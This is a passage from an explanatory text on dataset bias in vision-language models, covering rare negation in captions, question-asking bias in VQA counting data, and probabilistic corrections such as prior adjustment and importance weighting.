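For comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. The estimates are rough because they come from a sample of 100. The true share of LAION-2B captions that involve counting, for example, could plausibly be between about 1.1% and 2.5%. Even with that uncertainty, negation would still be very uncommon in all four.

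Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, got a similar result for LAION-400M, a smaller collection. They found a negation term in 2.91 million of 414 million captions, or 0.70%. Many of these terms were unrelated to what the picture showed. Examples include a caption about a rib recipe with which the reader would "NOT fail" and one about changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings".

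If 0.1% of LAION-2B's captions contain real negation, the dataset has about two million examples of it. But Kamath and colleagues point out that CLIP can be trained on these captions without learning to use the negation. CLIP learns by matching each caption in a batch to its own image, and a caption about a man without a shirt playing tennis is easy to match using only the man and the tennis, so the word "without" hardly ever decides the match. This would help explain CLIP's low score in a test by Park and colleagues, in which it chose between descriptions such as "wearing glasses" and "not wearing glasses" for photographs of faces. It averaged 60.8% over 40 attributes, where guessing would have given 50%.

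Counting is much more common in COCO and Molmo than in LAION-2B, but negation increases less, and less consistently. People describing images for PixMo were asked to mention objects and their counts, but not absences. Kamath and colleagues confirmed that people can mention absences when instructed to, so the shortage isn't because absence is especially hard to put into words. These figures all describe data for older models. Outsiders can't repeat the count for the leading commercial models because their developers don't publish the training data.

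### Captions that language models write

Developers increasingly use language models to write training text, but this text is also likely to leave out what is absent. Much of LLaVA-1.5's data came from GPT-4, which learned mostly from human writing. When someone asks GPT-4 for a general description of a picture of a cat and a dog, the most likely output is the kind of description a person would write, which wouldn't mention that the picture has no parrots.

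Explicit requests help only if the model writing the text can carry them out. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5's data asked for object counts, and its text contains numbers somewhat more often than COCO's captions, but the estimated share of real counting is lower, at 6.0% against 10.4% for COCO. Kamath and colleagues report that many of the texts they rejected gave a wrong count or confused left and right, which fits GPT-4's known weaknesses at the time. A model trained on such text learns from the other model's mistakes as well as its omissions.

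The evidence that GPT-4 inherited the habit of omitting negation is less direct. The share of real negation in LLaVA-1.5's training mixture is 1.4%, which is low but about 14 times COCO's. Longer texts have more chances to include a "not", and the mixture also contains datasets that people wrote. The figures are consistent with GPT-4 having the habit, but a proper test would have people and GPT-4 describe the same pictures at the same length.

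### What the keyword search misses

Kamath and colleagues' manual check removes false matches but can't recover captions their search missed. This matters most for negation, because their list of search terms left out "no" and "without". In van Miltenburg and colleagues' Flickr30K count, "no" (371 uses) and "without" (141) made up 57% of all negation terms, while "not" and "n't" made up only 30%. If COCO has the same mix, 30% of its 0.54% would be about 0.16%, close to the 0.2% Kamath and colleagues found before checking.

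The estimate of 0.1% real negation in COCO is therefore probably too low. Slightly over half of the Flickr30K negations were salient absences. If the proportion were the same in COCO, about 0.3% of captions would mention something missing. That is three times the published estimate but still rare, and many of those captions would mention missing shirts.

Captions can record absence without a negation word. "An empty car park" means there are no cars, and "shirtless" means there is no shirt, but neither search would have found these phrases. The search for counting also started at two, so it would have missed "zero giraffes" as well as "no giraffes". It therefore can't measure how often the training data give a count of zero, which matters most for the giraffe question.

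The largest gap in the caption counts is probably question-answering data, which is in the training mixtures of both Molmo and LLaVA-1.5. If someone asks whether there is a dog in the picture and the recorded answer is "no", the example clearly states an absence, but a search for "not" and "n't" misses it. Park and colleagues found enough "no" answers in a VQA dataset to build 82,000 new captions with negation from them. Absence is therefore less rare in this data than the caption counts suggest, at least where people asked yes-or-no questions.

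## Why do "how many" questions almost never have the answer zero?

A question-answering dataset could easily record that an object is absent, because the answer "no" or "0" is enough. How often it does so depends on what the people writing the questions know. Those who wrote questions for the first large VQA dataset were looking at the images, and they mostly asked about things in them.

### Questions to stump a robot

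For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions about COCO photographs, three for each. Each of the three came from a different paid worker, who saw the photograph and any questions already asked about it. In pilot studies, the researchers asked people for questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would find hard. The robot prompt led to the most interesting questions, so they kept it. In the final instructions, they told workers that the robot could already name and locate every object in the scene, and asked for a question that it probably couldn't answer but that any person looking at the picture could.

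These instructions discourage questions about absent things, although nobody seems to have intended that. A robot that can name every object could easily answer "is there a giraffe?", so that question wouldn't stump it. The researchers also warned that they would reject "generic questions that can be asked of many other scenes". "How many giraffes are there?" is generic when asked about a car park, because it could be asked about almost any scene. Workers who wanted to be paid were better off asking about something odd in the picture, as in one of the published examples, "What is the mustache made of?"

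Ten other workers then answered each question in a few words. A model's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial marks if one or two did. This rule is more lenient than it looks, and it affects several of the figures below.

### Visual priming bias

Visual priming bias is the skew that arises when people write questions while looking at the image, and so ask about what is in it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (*Making the V in VQA Matter*) credit the observation to Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (*Yin and Yang*, 2015). Their example is that people ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only about pictures that have a clock tower. In the VQA data, the answer to questions that start with "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. A program that answers "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the picture,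 scores 87% on those questions.

The dataset as a whole leans towards "yes" much less than this. Agrawal and colleagues found that "yes" makes up 59% of the answers to yes-or-no questions. Many of the "no" answers must therefore come from other kinds of questions, such as those starting with "Is the man standing", where the answer is "no" 69% of the time. Such a "no" denies something about a man who is in the picture. A model can be trained on thousands of these answers and still get very few examples where "no" means that an object is absent.

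The most common answer to counting questions is "2", which Goyal and colleagues report is correct for 39% of questions that start with "How many". That is higher than the published answer counts seem to allow. Agrawal and colleagues list "2" as the answer 80,031 times in a set of about 2.48 million answers, and about 10% of questions start with "how many". Even if every "2" answered one of these questions, it would make up only 31% of their answers. The lenient scoring probably explains the difference, since "2" gets full marks on a question where three people said "2" and seven said "3". It would also explain why Zhang and colleagues report that always answering "yes" scores 68% on yes-or-no questions, when only 59% of the answers are "yes".

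### How often the answer is zero

In the same list, the answer "0" appears 8,812 times, about 2.9% of all answers to questions that call for a number. Some of those questions don't ask for a count, such as those about the number on a player's shirt. If every zero answered a "how many" question, zeros would make up 3.5% of the answers to such questions, or 3.8% with the 908 answers of "none" included. Zero was the seventh most common number, a little behind six and ahead of seven.

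About one in thirty counting questions in this dataset has the answer zero, so "almost never" is somewhat too strong. The share is still far lower than it would be if the questions were chosen at random. An average COCO photograph contains about 3.5 of the 80 labelled kinds of object, so if someone picked a photograph and a kind at random and asked how many there were, the answer would be zero about 96% of the time.

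The two shares together give a rough measure of how strongly people prefer to ask about what they see. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{asked}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{asked}\mid\text{absent})}=\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{asked})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{asked})}\times\frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})}\approx\frac{97}{3}\times\frac{76.5}{3.5}\approx 700.$$

By this estimate, workers were about 700 times more likely to ask for the count of an object in the picture than of one that wasn't. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because people also count things that COCO has no label for, and an answer of zero doesn't always mean that the object is absent. For example, someone may ask how many of the people in a photograph are wearing hats when none of them are. If many of the zeros are like that, the true ratio is higher than 700.

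The share of questions with the answer zero is quite different in other counting datasets, depending on how their makers collected the questions. For *TallyQA*, Acharya, Kafle and Kanan (2018) wanted harder counting questions than people usually ask, and they set up a separate task in which paid workers wrote questions with the answer zero. They also generated some automatically, which they call "absurd" questions. A program found objects that were absent from a photograph according to COCO's labels, then borrowed a question about counting one of those objects from elsewhere in the dataset.

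TallyQA's published results put limits on the share of zeros in its two test sets, one of simple questions and one of complex ones. Always answering "2" is right for 24.5% of the simple questions and 15.9% of the complex ones, or about 8,100 questions in all. Dancette, Cadene and colleagues (2020) report in *Overcoming Statistical Shortcuts for Open-ended Visual Counting* that 15,451 of the 38,589 test answers are even numbers. Subtracting the twos leaves about 7,300, so zeros can make up at most 19% of all answers. Some of the 7,300 must be fours, sixes and larger even numbers. If larger counts get steadily rarer, though, these can't outnumber the threes, fives and other odd numbers above one, which a similar subtraction puts at about 4,000. At least 3,300 answers, or 9%, should then be zeros.

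Zero's share of 9% to 19% is several times its share in the first VQA dataset, and people had to be asked specifically for questions with that answer. *PaliGemma* (2024), which describes a small vision-language model, treats TallyQA's surplus of the answers 0, 1 and 2 as a fault. It recommends CountBench instead, a set of 540 web images whose captions give the number of some object in the picture. CountBench avoids the surplus of small numbers, but it has no zero answers because every question is about an object counted in the caption.

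It is less clear how often the answer is zero in VQA v2, the second version of the VQA dataset. Goyal and colleagues built it by pairing most questions with a second, similar picture that has a different answer, which should have turned some positive counts into zeros. Two findings suggest that it did, though neither gives the percentage of zeros. First, "2" was the most common number in the original version, whereas "1" is the most common answer in the training set used in *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering* (Trott, Xiong and Socher, 2017), which combines 47,542 of VQA v2's counting questions with 36,100 from another dataset. Second, *Seeing past words* (Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model given further training on VQA v2 also did very well on another dataset's zero-answer questions, which would be hard to explain if VQA v2 had hardly any zeros.

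### What a "how many" question takes for granted

People ask about things that are there partly because they can see the picture. The wording of the question is another reason, and it would matter even if they couldn't see the picture.

Linguists say that a sentence *presupposes* something if a speaker takes it for granted whether asserting the sentence, negating it or turning it into a question. "The giraffe is asleep", "The giraffe isn't asleep" and "Is the giraffe asleep?" all presuppose a giraffe. If there isn't one, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to the question, and a helpful person would ask "what giraffe?" instead.

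"None" is a valid answer to "How many giraffes are there?", but the question still suggests that there are some, because someone with no reason to expect giraffes would normally ask "Are there any giraffes?" first and ask how many only after a "yes".

A "how many" question can have the answer zero for two reasons. The object it presupposes may be present but lack the property asked about. Acharya and colleagues' instructions for writing zero-answer questions gave the example "How many dogs have spots?" for a picture of a dog without spots. Alternatively, the object itself may be absent, as when a question asks how many giraffes are in a picture of a car park. TallyQA's absurd questions are of this second kind, but the program that generated them relied on COCO's labels, while the test pictures come from a different collection, Visual Genome. Paid workers wrote all the complex test questions.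 The zeros in TallyQA's test sets are therefore probably mostly of the first kind, and a model could do well on them without ever reporting that an object is absent.

VQA v2 has a similar limit. Goyal and colleagues told workers choosing the second picture of a pair that any premise of the question had to be true of that picture. For example, "What is the woman doing?" needed a picture with a woman in it. This rule is sensible, since the question has no good answer otherwise, but it removes most false-premise questions from the new half of the dataset. It would also have ruled out pictures without giraffes for "How many giraffes are there?" if workers thought the question assumes some giraffes, rather than accepting "none" as a reasonable answer. The workers seem to have had no specific guidance on this.

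Shane's claim is thus more accurate for absent objects than for counting in general. About 3% of number answers in the first VQA dataset are zero, and the share in which the counted object is missing from the picture must be smaller.

### Askers who can't see the picture

Shane's giraffe story, however, is about Visual Chatbot, which was trained on Visual Dialog rather than the VQA dataset. Das, Kottur and colleagues designed Visual Dialog in 2017 to avoid visual priming bias. They paired paid workers in a live chat, where one worker saw a COCO photograph and its caption, while the other saw only the caption and had to ask ten questions to imagine the scene better.

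The people who asked the questions in Visual Dialog couldn't see the picture, which undermines the simplest version of Shane's explanation, that people looked at photographs and asked about the giraffes they saw. These askers often guessed wrong, so the data contain many "no" answers. Das and colleagues report that only about 47% of the yes-or-no answers are "yes".

The explanation may still hold for Visual Dialog in another form, because the askers had read the caption. Captions rarely mention what is missing, so reading one can have the same effect as glimpsing the picture. If the caption is "giraffes standing near a fence", "How many giraffes?" is an obvious first question, and the answer is almost certainly two or more. If the caption is "cars parked outside a shop", the asker might well want to know how many people there are, and the answer could easily be none. On this account, Visual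 Dialog should have a fair number of zeros for people and cars, which could be in almost any scene, and almost none for giraffes, which people would ask about only if the caption had mentioned them.

If that is right, Shane was correct that people "didn't tend to" ask how many giraffes there were when the answer was zero, but the reason was the caption and the conventions of asking questions, rather than the sight of a giraffe. Nobody appears to have checked, although the dialogues are public and it would be simple to find the questions about the number of giraffes and count how many have the answer zero.

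Her other observations fit less well. Visual Chatbot nearly always said "yes" to questions of the form "Do these have those?", even though slightly more than half of the yes-or-no answers in its training data were "no". The share of "no" answers may vary greatly between types of question, as it does in VQA. The model may also have had trouble with questions unlike any in its training data, and "Do bunnies have spaceships?" is surely one of those. In either case, the frequency of "yes" in the whole dataset can't explain the behaviour.

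Blind people know even less about a photograph when they ask about it, since they can't see it and have no caption. Agrawal and colleagues describe an earlier application, VizWiz, that let blind people take a picture and ask someone else a question about it. Gurari and colleagues published a dataset of about 31,000 of these questions in 2018. More than a quarter of them can't be answered from the photograph, often because it is blurred or the object they ask about is out of the frame.

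So when askers can't see, their premises fail much more often, as the visual-priming account predicts. But VizWiz doesn't supply the missing zero counts. Its users are generally holding or facing the thing they're asking about, and they tend to ask what it is or what its label says. Relatively few ask for a count. When a premise does fail, the recorded answer is usually "unanswerable", not zero. If someone asks how many tablets are left in a packet and the photograph shows only the edge of a table, "none" would be wrong and possibly dangerous. Training on VizWiz therefore gives a model practice at declining to answer, which is a separate skill from reporting that an object is absent.

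### Models that answer without the picture

A skew in the questions is harmful only if models learn it. The standard way to check is to train a model on the questions and answers without the images and measure its accuracy. This question-only model gets all its correct answers from patterns in the wording.

These patterns helped models considerably on the first VQA dataset. Agrawal and colleagues' best question-only network scored 50.4%, and adding the image raised the score to only 57.8%. By comparison, always answering "yes" scored 29.7%, and giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 37.5%. People who answered without seeing the picture scored 40.8%, almost ten points less than the question-only network. They had only general knowledge to rely on, while the network had also learned what the dataset's workers tended to ask and answer.

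The results by question type show where the picture made a difference. The model in this table treats the question as an unordered set of words, and all scores are percentages.

| Question starts with | Model, question only | Model, with image | People, question only | People, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What sport" | 38.0 | 81.1 | 17.9 | 95.6 |
| "What animal" | 23.1 | 59.7 | 17.7 | 92.5 |
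| "Is there" | 86.5 | 86.4 | 72.5 | 96.4 |
| "How many" | 43.8 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 86.3 |

Giving the model the image more than doubled its score on questions about sports and animals, but made no difference on "is there" questions and slightly lowered its score on counting questions. On the two question types most relevant to reporting absent objects, the model was therefore about as accurate with the image as when it guessed from the wording alone.

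Besides priming, another possible reason is the image encoder. Its single list of numbers for the whole picture described the general scene fairly well but may have kept little information about how many of anything there were. Acharya and colleagues similarly suggest that averaging over the parts of an image destroys the information a model needs for counting. A model that can't count answers from its prior, however people collected the data. It does this more often when its vision is weak, and the skew in the data determines which wrong answer it gives.

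Better image processing did help. On Trott and colleagues' counting questions, always answering "1" scores 33.8%, and a network given only the question scores 36.8%, so the wording adds only three percentage points. Their model, which picks out detected objects one at a time and counts them, scores 57.7%.

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016), Agrawal, Batra and Parikh asked individual models the same question about many different images. The models often gave the same answer regardless of the image, a tendency the researchers called being "stubborn". They also often settled on an answer after the first half of the question. Stubbornness isn't always a mistake, because the right answer to "Is there a clock" was "yes" nearly every time in that dataset. Testing whether the habit is harmful requires changing how often each answer is correct.

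In 2018 the same group created VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", by redividing the existing VQA questions between training and test so that each type of question had different common answers in the two sets. A model that relied on the training frequencies would therefore tend to answer wrongly. Every established model they tested scored more than 20 percentage points lower than on the ordinary division. Goyal and colleagues found a smaller loss of six or seven points for models trained on the first VQA dataset and tested on the paired pictures of VQA v2.

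Dancette and colleagues' version of this test is the closest to the giraffe problem because it changed only the frequencies of the counts. They removed 90% of the questions with even answers, including zero, from TallyQA's training set, and 90% of those with odd answers from the test sets. For comparison, they also held back some questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set.

| Model | Same frequencies as in training | Simple test questions, mostly even answers |
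|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.8 | 13.1 |
| Image only | 53.8 | 12.6 |
| Counter | 67.5 | 18.0 |
| RCN | 69.5 | 30.6 |
| Spatial Counting Network | 54.8 | 48.2 |

The question-only and image-only models have almost the same scores, as they would if both mostly answered "1". Counter and RCN are more informative because they were designed for counting and had both the question and the image. Each was right about two-thirds of the time when the frequencies matched, but lost more than half of that accuracy when they didn't.

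The last row is evidence that the even-numbered questions weren't simply harder. Dancette and colleagues' own model gives each region of the image a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, instead of choosing from a list of answers. It lost only about seven points, so the pictures contained enough information to answer many of the questions that Counter and RCN got wrong. Those models might instead have had too few examples of even answers to learn them, but this is hard to separate from the skew, which is itself a shortage of examples. The summing model copes better partly because it doesn't need to have seen many twos to answer "2". With TallyQA's ordinary frequencies, however, it scored only 63.2% on the simple questions, against 71.8% for RCN, so anyone who judged the two by the usual test would have chosen the model that depended more on the training frequencies.

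## How does a skewed dataset produce a confident wrong answer?

Training had fitted Counter and RCN to the answer frequencies of the collected data, which is why they lost so much accuracy when the common answers changed. This follows from a few lines of probability, which also show roughly how large a skew must be to change an answer.

### What training aims at

Let $x$ stand for everything the model receives (an image, and a question if there is one), let $y$ stand for the answer, and let $S=1$ mean that somebody collected the example. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. Suppose the data contain many examples that the model can't tell apart, and that a share $q(y)$ of them have the answer $y$. The average loss on these examples is

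$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y),$$

and it is smallest when the model's probabilities $p(y)$ equal the shares $q(y)$. If the recorded answer is "two" for 60 of 100 such examples and "three" for the other 40, a model that puts 60% on "two" has an average loss of 0.673. Putting 50% on "two" raises the loss to 0.693, and putting 90% on it raises the loss to 0.984. Training therefore pushes the model towards $p(y\mid x,S=1)$, the answer probabilities among collected examples.

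A different loss would probably not avoid this. *Any Reasonable Cost Function Can Be Used for a Posteriori Probability Approximation* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows that when a model chooses between two answers, training with any "reasonable cost function" gives outputs that can be converted into the same probabilities.

Large models do seem to get close to this target, at least at first. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a language model systematically gave its likelier responses too much or too little probability, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so training should remove most of the discrepancy. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.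 Afterwards it was less so. The derivation therefore fits the stages when a model imitates collected data better than the later stages, when graders score its answers.

### The selection formula

Bayes' rule relates the probabilities in the collected data to those in the world:

$$p(y\mid x,S=1)=p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(S=1\mid x,y)}{p(S=1\mid x)}.$$

The fraction compares how likely people are to collect a case with answer $y$ to how likely they are to collect an average case that has the same input $x$. If collection doesn't depend on the answer once $x$ is known, the fraction is 1. For example, a preference for sunny days leaves a dataset short of rainy pictures, but it doesn't by itself make "giraffe" a more probable answer for any given picture.

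Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) note in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* that researchers commonly assume the harmless kind of selection, in which the answer does not affect which examples are included. Giraffe photographs break that assumption because people take them when there is a giraffe to photograph. So do *VQA*'s counting questions, since workers were far more likely to ask for a count when there was something to count.

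By the same formula, selection has no effect when $x$ fully determines the answer, because $p(y\mid x)$ is then 0 or 1. Skewed collection can therefore mislead a model only when the information it extracts from the input leaves some doubt, even if the answer is obvious to a person. A person can see that an empty car park contains no giraffes, but an image encoder that keeps little information about counts may represent it much like many other pictures, and most of the pictures that came with "how many" questions had a positive answer.

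### Two worked examples

It is easier to see the size of the effect with odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(\text{not }y\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid \text{not }y)}\times\frac{p(y)}{p(\text{not }y)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the image favours the answer. The second is the prior odds. The numbers in both examples below are invented.

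Suppose a blurred photograph of something tall and blotchy at dusk is 50 times as likely to come from a scene with a giraffe as from one without. If 2% of the training images contain a giraffe, which is close to COCO's share, the odds of a giraffe are 50 × 2 to 98, or 100 to 98, and the probability is 50.5%. If only one in 100,000 of the users' images contains a giraffe, the odds are 50 to 99,999 and the probability is 0.05%. A model that has learned the training set's base rate will report a giraffe, and in use about 1,999 of every 2,000 such reports will be wrong.

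The other example is a counting question. Suppose the encoder detects a visual sign of emptiness that occurs in 80% of the pictures where the right count is zero and in 4% of the others, which makes it 20 times as common when the count is zero. Zero is the right answer to 0.5% of the counting questions in the training data, but to half of those asked in use. The table covers 10,000 questions from training and 10,000 from use.

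| | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer is zero | 50 | 5,000 |
| Zero answers where the sign appears | 40 | 4,000 |
| Other answers where the sign appears | 398 | 200 |
| Probability of zero when the sign appears | 9% | 95% |

Even if the share of zeros were 3%, roughly what it was in the first VQA dataset, the probability of zero would be only 38%. The 50% figure is a guess that users ask about absent things as often as present ones.

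### How a lean becomes a fixed answer

A model that assigns zero a probability of 9% has 91% left to divide among "one", "two", "three" and so on. Suppose "two" is the most likely of these, at 36%. A program that always outputs the most likely answer will then output "two", and the user can't tell from that answer that the model assigned it a probability of only 36%.

Choosing the most likely answer also exaggerates the skew. In the earlier example with 60 twos and 40 threes, a program that can't tell the pictures apart does best by answering "two" every time, so a 60:40 split in the data becomes 100:0 in the answers. This strategy is right 60% of the time, while answering "two" for a random 60% of the pictures and "three" for the rest would be right only 52% of the time. Some programs instead pick words at random according to the model's probabilities, which would preserve the split, but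 developers often reduce this randomness for factual questions.

This would help explain the "stubborn" models that gave one answer to a question regardless of the image. It also weakens Shane's first inference about Visual Chatbot, because a dataset with a modest share of zeros could have produced the same behaviour as one with none.

### Why the usual test doesn't reveal it

Developers normally test a model on a held-back part of the collected data, so the test data has the same skew as the training data. In the counting example, suppose one model never answers zero and another answers zero whenever the sign of emptiness appears. For simplicity, suppose also that both count perfectly the rest of the time.

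| | Accuracy on the held-back test | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Never answers zero | 99.5% | 50% |
| Answers zero when the sign appears | 95.9% | 88% |

The second model gets 40 more zeros right on the test but wrongly changes 398 positive answers to zero, so its test score is clearly worse. A developer who chose by that score would pick the first model, which fails on half of the users' questions, and fixing that fault would lower its score.

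Researchers who work on rare categories have long known about this problem. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana et al., 2020) avoids it by using the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each category. With two categories, "zero" and "not zero", the first model's balanced error is 50% and the second's is 12%. This comparison works only if the test contains some zeros.

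### Missing what is rare

The same arithmetic makes models overlook things that are rare in their training data. Suppose a dataset has 100 dogs for every goat, and the details of a photograph favour a goat over a dog by 30 to 1. The odds of a goat are then 30 to 100, a probability of about 23%, so the model will report a dog. Something similar may have happened when taggers labelled indoor sheep as cats, because a kitchen in the training photographs was far more likely to contain a cat than a sheep.

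Menon and colleagues removed images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, until the most common category had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Networks trained on the reduced collections in the ordinary way made most of their mistakes on the rare categories. An imbalanced dataset can therefore lead a model both to report an absent giraffe and to overlook a goat. Making the model report animals more often would reduce the number of missed goats but increase false reports of giraffes.

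### Correcting a prior

If only the base rates of the answers differ between training and use, the problem is a prior shift and has a simple remedy. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002) gives the formula, which was already well known:

$$p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}.$$

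One can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it by multiplying each by the ratio of the new base rate to the old one, then rescaling them to add up to 1. For the blotchy shape at dusk, this means multiplying 50.5% by 0.00001/0.02 and 49.5% by 0.99999/0.98. After rescaling, the first probability is 0.05%, which is right for the new population.

Usually nobody knows the new base rates. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from a batch of new, unlabelled cases. Their program starts from the training rates, corrects the model's output for each new case, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate of the rates. It then repeats this with the new estimate until the estimate settles. They tested the method on an artificial two-category problem, using a small neural network trained on 500 cases of each category and test sets of 1,000 cases with different proportions.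 All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

| True share of the first category | Estimated share | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, estimated rates | Accuracy, true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 30 | 33.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 50 | 49.2 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| 70 | 66.8 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| 90 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

The gains are small, but the shift was also small. Going from an even split to 10% changes the prior odds by a factor of nine, whereas the giraffe example changes them by a factor of about 2,000. Estimates of how common something is are also likely to be worse for very rare things. An estimate of 14.7% when the truth is 10% does little harm, but an error of even one percentage point would ruin the correction for giraffes.

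Menon and colleagues applied the same idea to larger image networks. Such a network computes a score for each category, called a logit, then turns the scores into probabilities. Subtracting the logarithm of a category's training frequency from its logit has the same effect as dividing its probability by that frequency. This corrects the model for cases where every category is equally common. Menon and colleagues made the adjustment either after training or as part of the training loss. The figures are balanced errors in per cent, so lower is better.

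| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Adjustment after training | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjustment in the loss | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

Both versions helped on every dataset, but most of the error remained. A category with few examples has a low prior, and the network also has little chance to learn what its members look like. Adjusting the prior can help only with the first of these problems.

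A more obvious remedy is to give mistakes on rare categories more weight during training. Menon and colleagues explain why this can have little effect. A network large enough to fit every training example perfectly already has a loss of about zero, so giving some examples more weight barely changes it.

The size of the adjustment is also uncertain. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the prior a network effectively learns can differ from the frequencies in its training data, so subtracting those frequencies may correct too much or too little. It instead estimates the prior from the model's own predictions, which is similar to covering the photograph and checking what the model still predicts.

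Equal base rates aren't always the right aim. They suit the counting example, where half of the users' questions have the answer zero. But raising the giraffe detector's prior from 2% to 50% would raise the probability of a giraffe in the blurred photograph from 50.5% to 98%, when the right figure for its users is 0.05%. The reviewer of Shane's book made the same objection to balancing the sandwiches.

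### Cases that nobody collected

Another approach corrects the training data rather than the model's output. Cortes and colleagues analyse a standard method that gives each training example $z$ the weight

$$w(z)=\frac{P(S=1)}{P(S=1\mid z)}.$$

If a photo of an empty hillside has one-hundredth of the average chance of getting into the dataset, each one that is included is weighted as 100 examples. If the weights are exact, the expected training loss is the same as for an unbiased sample.

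Estimating the weights is the hard part. When selection doesn't depend on the answer, one can compare the dataset with a large unlabelled sample from the true population. With giraffes, selection does depend on the answer, and there is no sample of everything people might have photographed. The weights can also become very large. If a dataset has only three empty hillsides and each counts as 1,000 examples, the model may learn the peculiarities of those three, such as a particular fence. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites Liu and Ziebart's finding that this method's errors can become excessively large when the selection bias is strong.

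Weighting can't make up for a case that had no chance of being collected, because the training set has no examples of it to weight. Cortes and colleagues' proof requires every case that can occur in use to have some chance of entering the training set, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) makes the same assumption in a model where that chance depends on both the image and the answer. Correcting the output doesn't help either, because the formula would divide by the answer's share of the training set, which is zero. A real network would still give the missing answer some small probability, but multiplying it by a large number wouldn't make it evidence about the image.

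A low prior on zero and a lack of zero examples need different remedies, although both can make a model answer "two" when there are no giraffes. If 0.5% of the training questions have the answer zero, the model has had some chance to learn what a zero looks like, and correcting the prior can help it use what it learned. If none do, somebody has to collect examples, unless the model can generalize from similar cases. Visual Dialog, for example, probably contains zeros for people and cars. A model trained on it might learn to recognize when any named object is absent, or it might learn only that some streets have no people or cars.

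To test whether a model has learned to recognize zeros, one could raise its prior for "zero" and see which answers change. A model that has learned this will switch to "zero" mostly on pictures where that is correct, while one that hasn't will switch about as often on pictures that contain the object.

### Shouldn't clear evidence outweigh any prior?

A good objection to much of this is that priors matter when evidence is weak, and a sharp daylight photograph is very strong evidence. If an image is ten million times more likely with a giraffe present than without one, the probability of a giraffe is 99% even with a base rate of one in 100,000. Likewise, a clear picture of an empty car park should outweigh any prior expectation of giraffes.

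This objection is right about the simplest account of frequency errors. With a base rate of 2%, the evidence in the image has to favour a giraffe by more than 49 to 1 before a giraffe is more likely than not, and a picture of an ordinary car park contains no such evidence. The frequency of giraffes in a dataset might lead a model to report one when the image shows a strange shape at dusk, but it can't make the model report giraffes in clear pictures of unrelated scenes.

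Evidence in an image helps only if the model can extract it. In an example from text, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 each time. The prompt contains all the information needed to find the correct answer, 1, but language models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error mainly to a poor model for the task, not to unfamiliar questions. A vision-language model would have a similar problem if its image encoder did not preserve counts.

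Backgrounds are a more serious problem for the objection, because a model can learn to treat them as evidence for an object. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the training data have 100 green hillsides with sheep for every one without, but only one hillside in ten has sheep in the region where people use the model. Given a picture of an empty hillside, the model detects no woolly shapes, which lowers the odds of sheep by a factor of 10 (not more, since distant sheep can be tiny). The model's odds in favour of sheep fall from 100:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. The correct odds are 1:90, or about 1%.

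A clearer photograph of the grass won't help here, and may make the model more confident that this is the sort of place where sheep appear. Better evidence about the animals themselves would help, but a model that can already predict sheep from grass 99% of the time gains little in training by learning to detect them. Torralba and Efros's "lazy classifier" could learn to detect boats from water in the same way.

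Correcting the overall base rate of sheep doesn't solve this either. If sheep are equally common in the training data and in use, the correction changes nothing, and the model still reports sheep on empty hillsides. The correction is valid only if the pictures without sheep are of the same kind in both populations, but in training they are mostly kitchens and streets, while in use they include many empty hillsides. Fixing the error requires knowing the base rate of sheep in each setting, or adding pictures of empty hillsides to the training data. The wording of a question can mislead a model in the same way if nearly every training question about giraffes came with a picture of a giraffe.

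The objection rules out one explanation and leaves two others, poor extraction and misleading cues. The arithmetic shows only that these could produce the errors. Experiments are needed to determine how much of real models' behaviour they explain.

### Why the model guesses

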